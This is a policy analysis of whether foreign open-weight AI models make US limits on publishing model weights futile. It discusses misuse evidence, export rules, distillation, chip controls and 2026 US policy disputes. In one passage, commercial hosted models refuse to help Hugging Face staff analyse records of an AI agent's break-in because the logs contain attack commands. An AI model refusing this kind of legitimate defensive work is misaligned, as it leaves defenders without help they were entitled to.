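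Foreign open-weight models also reduce the harm a US restriction would do to defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran on their own machines.

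The incident illustrates the value of open weights to a defender, but those weights were Chinese and would have stayed available under a US restriction on publication. If a foreign model can replace an American one for attackers, it can often do so for defenders too. Foreign supply then lowers both the protection from a restriction, *R* − *R\**, and the part of *C* that comes from lost defensive work. The rest of *C* remains, including lost business for American developers and the loss to any defender whose employer forbids Chinese models.

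### Evidence of misuse

In 2024 there was little evidence that open-weight language models were helping attackers much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of malicious users successfully using one to automate the search for software flaws. NTIA noted that Llama 2 may have helped attackers download other people's login credentials, and thought phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term use. It also suggested that hackers might not think it worth the effort to rebuild their methods around open models.

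By late 2026 some attackers had made the effort. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", which were originally written for security testing and use AI agents to carry out attacks, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent framework, Artex.

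According to the NCSC, the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect for now, because the frameworks generate a lot of conspicuous network activity.

This evidence supports the foreign-availability argument for models no better than those already public. Withholding such a model would leave attackers with the ones they already have, and a limit on publishing weights would not affect the illegal resale of closed models. But the NCSC's account also shows that a model can add risk without adding a new skill, because the attackers gained speed, scale and low cost. A US model that was cheaper to run or succeeded more often could therefore increase the risk even if it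 had no new capabilities. Martin names six frameworks but no AI models, so it is unclear how much of the rise involved American weights and how much involved Chinese ones.

### A baseline in export law

The US government briefly included the comparison with published weights in its export rules. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule did not in any way inhibit the publication of open weights, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

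This exemption arose because US export regulations do not cover "published" software and technology, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. It is therefore poor evidence that officials had judged open weights to be safe. It also had the odd result that a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them worldwide without one.

Open models also determined which closed models the rule covered. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the control excluded any closed model less powerful than the most powerful model with published weights. BIS measured power by the number of computing operations used in training. A more powerful open-weight release would automatically have freed more closed models from the control, as the objection about a rising baseline predicts. BIS believed that no existing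 model met the criteria for control.

The number of training operations is a crude measure of whether one model can replace another. A large but mediocre open-weight model could have exempted a closed model from the controls, even if the closed model was far better at writing exploits and had simply taken less computing to train. The rule was never tested in practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It also told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

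## Checking whether the foreign supply depends on US policy

In warning that the risks would persist "regardless of U.S. policy," NTIA assumes that foreign developers will publish comparable weights and that no US rule can change this. Suppose Chinese developers would publish a substitute for a given US model *T* months after its release. A ban on publishing the US model would delay attackers who rely on free downloads by *T* months. If the ban also slowed the Chinese developers by *d* months, the delay would be *T* + *d*. If *T* is six and *d* is two, these attackers would wait eight months.

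But *d* can also be negative. NTIA suggests on page 22 that foreign states and companies may not want to pay for their own models while they can use open American ones. Taking away the American models would give them a reason to build their own. If that brought the Chinese model forward by two months, attackers would wait only four months. The value of *d* depends on what Chinese developers get from the United States, which could be open weights, the outputs of closed models, or chips.

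### American open weights

On page 20 NTIA wrote that "leading labs" had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2 to build models of similar capability. It did not name the laboratories in that sentence, although the passage concerns "countries of concern". A developer can copy an architecture, which is the layout of a model's calculations, from a technical paper and train new weights from scratch. A limit on weights alone would not prevent this, but it would stop a laboratory from training the finished American weights further. NTIA saw reusing weights this way as a way around US chip controls, since a country with the weights could invest less in semiconductors and still get a model that performs as well.

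Defenders of the foreign-availability argument reply that Chinese laboratories now lead in open-weight models and no longer need American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro does score higher on the general index than Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and a developer gains little by starting from a model weaker than its own. So *d* is probably close to zero for the models that US companies have been publishing.

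The reply depends on US companies keeping their best models closed. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, which no foreign open-weight model matches, Chinese laboratories could immediately build on them. A restriction that blocked such a release would withhold both the model and a starting point for the next Chinese one.

### Outputs of closed models

Chinese developers can also learn from American models by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July the administration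 accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Three US security agencies followed on 8 September with an advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. American technology companies also use distillation. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter to policymakers, calls it a widely used way to improve and evaluate models. The signatories asked the government to deal separately with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

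Sources disagree about how much Chinese laboratories owe to distillation. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, US companies could lengthen the lag considerably by finding and closing the accounts that collect their models' outputs. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one general index, which is weak evidence against the official's view. A model that only imitates another would not be expected to surpass it, but Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on the outputs of several American models.

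A restriction on US open releases would hardly affect distillation as it happens now, because the models worth copying are closed. The restriction would matter if a US company proposed to publish a frontier model. Anyone with the weights could then generate as many outputs for training as their hardware allowed, without any company seeing it.

Other measures address distillation directly. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let AI companies share information about distillation attacks and coordinate their responses, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026).

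### Chips

A ban on publishing American weights would not change which chips Chinese laboratories can buy. Chip controls may affect the foreign supply more than any rule on publication. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that controls on chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and model know-how can "delay and degrade" China's ability to train frontier models (FDD, 2025).

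Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but points out that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models, partly because better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. The two accounts are compatible, because a laboratory short of chips can publish good models but do so later than it otherwise would have. The lags that evaluators measure don't show whether the controls delay releases, because nobody knows how long the lags would have been without them. Later releases can show whether the lag grows, as Ahmed forecasts.

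Smuggling chips into China weakens the controls, but it also suggests that Chinese buyers cannot get equally good chips at home. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion.

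Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage at which a product depends on something that few suppliers can provide. Training is a chokepoint because it requires advanced chips, but distribution is not, because anyone can copy the weights once they are published. For Chinese models, this argument implies that the United States has some influence before a laboratory trains a model and almost none after the weights are online.

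NTIA's phrase "regardless of U.S. policy" is therefore too broad. A ban on publishing American weights would probably do little to slow Chinese releases, but policy on chips and on access to closed models might slow them considerably. An official who wants a publication rule to provide more time could combine it with those measures, which would increase *T*.

### If every country waits for the others

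The foreign-availability argument is about a country that acts alone, and any other country that publishes models can use it too. A simple two-country model shows where this leads. Suppose one publisher is enough to cause the full harm, and each country avoids harm worth *B* if neither publishes. Restriction costs a country *C*. A country that publishes while the other restricts gains customers worth *A*. Compared with both publishing, one country's results are:

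| Its own choice | Other country publishes | Other country restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 0 | *A* |
| Restrict | −*C* | *B* − *C* |

If the other country publishes, a country that restricts loses *C* and gains nothing, as the foreign-availability argument holds. But if the other country restricts, the better choice depends on the values of *A*, *B* and *C*. With *B* at 10, *C* at 4 and *A* at 2, a country gets 6 from restricting and 2 from publishing, so each would keep an agreement to restrict as long as it trusted the other to do the same. With *A* at 8, each would do better by breaking the agreement and publishing, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties. In both cases, the two countries are worse off if each assumes that the other will publish than if both restrict.

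An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States must avoid regulating AI because China will not regulate it. The table supports this view if China's choice depends on America's. If China would publish regardless of what the United States did, only the column in which the other country publishes would matter.

The evidence on Chinese willingness to exercise restraint is mixed and comes mostly from one company. Moonshot voluntarily limited a dangerous skill by deciding to remove hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, without any treaty. But it still published the model, and it had given outsiders little time to test Kimi K3. Moonshot's decision does not show what the Chinese government would accept or what DeepSeek would do.

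A deal between the United States and China might not be enough to limit the supply of open models. NTIA listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively support open models. Developers there would undermine a deal only if they could build models comparable to the ones it covered.

### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026, US officials were considering a different kind of restriction, on the use of Chinese models inside the United States. The idea predated Kimi K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off US access without a licence.

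K3 revived these efforts. The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The New York Times reported the discussions, and The Decoder summarised them in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

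Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied on 24 July with the open-weights letter. They urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after release, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, noted that they did not mention China. They also did not argue that foreign models would make a US restriction futile. Their remark about innovation moving overseas resembles NTIA's warning about investment and talent, which concerns the domestic cost *C*, not how much protection a restriction gives.

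The companies also had commercial reasons to object. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that widely available models bring Nvidia more chip customers and give companies such as Replit, which build products on other firms' models, cheaper models to build on. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ban on open models protectionist and ineffective, and said he cared more about chip exports, distillation and safety tests for both open and closed models. He also doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. These priorities also suit Anthropic's business, because it sells closed models that compete with free Chinese ones.

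Part of the foreign-availability argument applies equally to a ban on Chinese models. Attackers abroad could still download them, and so could Americans willing to break the law. NTIA observed that a country that prohibits open weights while others allow them must find a way to keep its citizens off foreign websites. A Just Security article predicts that a rush to ban Chinese models would fail because nobody can recall weights such as K3's from the machines that already hold them. A ban on using Chinese models would do even less to keep hacking tools from criminals than a ban on publishing American ones, which can at least prevent a model's release.

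The foreign-availability argument does not apply to rules meant to protect the people who use the models. The same article cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 is up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A rule that kept R1 out of government networks could prevent that harm even if everyone else could still download the model, because government agencies would obey the rule.

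The two restrictions would also affect defenders differently. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, defenders could still use Chinese ones, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. A ban on Chinese models would remove that option, and the two bans together would leave law-abiding defenders with older open models while attackers kept the newest. Sanctions that cut a laboratory's income or its access to American technology might reduce future releases, but they would not affect weights already in circulation.

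Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and making access to the US market depend on the results. This would give Chinese companies that want American customers a reason to make their models safer.

The administration backed away from the curbs for now after industry protests and turned its attention to American models, according to The Decoder. It defended open-weight development while continuing to accuse Chinese companies of theft. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The publicity may persuade American businesses to switch models, but attackers have no reason to switch.

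### The June 2026 directive on closed models

The administration had treated closed American models much more strictly. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

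The order took effect at once because Anthropic ran the models itself. No developer could have cut off access to published weights in this way. The order also withheld models that foreign laboratories could not yet fully replace, since even Kimi K3, released a month later, was well behind the leading US models at writing exploits. But American customers, including defenders, lost access too.

The shutdown was temporary for the Fable line, and by December the public could use its successor, Fable 5.2. Government clearance of new models continued after the shutdown ended. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says this formalised government approval for the public release of frontier models.

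The White House's AI framework relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and takes a hands-off approach to open weights, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios, referring to two Chinese models. In October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. Foreign availability can justify exempting American open models that are no better than Chinese ones, but not an open-weight release as capable as Mythos 5.

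### Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers of advanced models need approval before release. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, and independent organisations would carry them out. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which leaves out open models. They do not specify whether "release" includes publishing weights or whether foreign developers would need approval. The strength of the foreign-availability argument depends on both points.

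If the bill covers only hosted models, the argument has limited force. A Chinese open-weight model could replace a blocked US model for some tasks, but the regulator would still withhold whatever the US model did better.

If the bill also covers American open weights, the regulator would decide on one model at a time and could compare each with the foreign models already available. The comparison would count against blocking Ergo but not against blocking the weights of Fable 5.2. Another Just Security article, which opposes export controls on open models because they would hurt American innovation without effectively reducing foreign risks, also recommends deciding model by model. Foreign availability would then be a reason to approve a particular model, but would not by itself be a reason to reject the bill.

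If foreign developers need approval too, the regulator would influence them mainly by controlling their access to American customers and cloud companies. Chinese laboratories might submit their models for testing to get that business, but any that didn't want it could publish their weights from Beijing without approval. A US refusal to approve a model would then have much the same weaknesses as the ban that officials considered in July.
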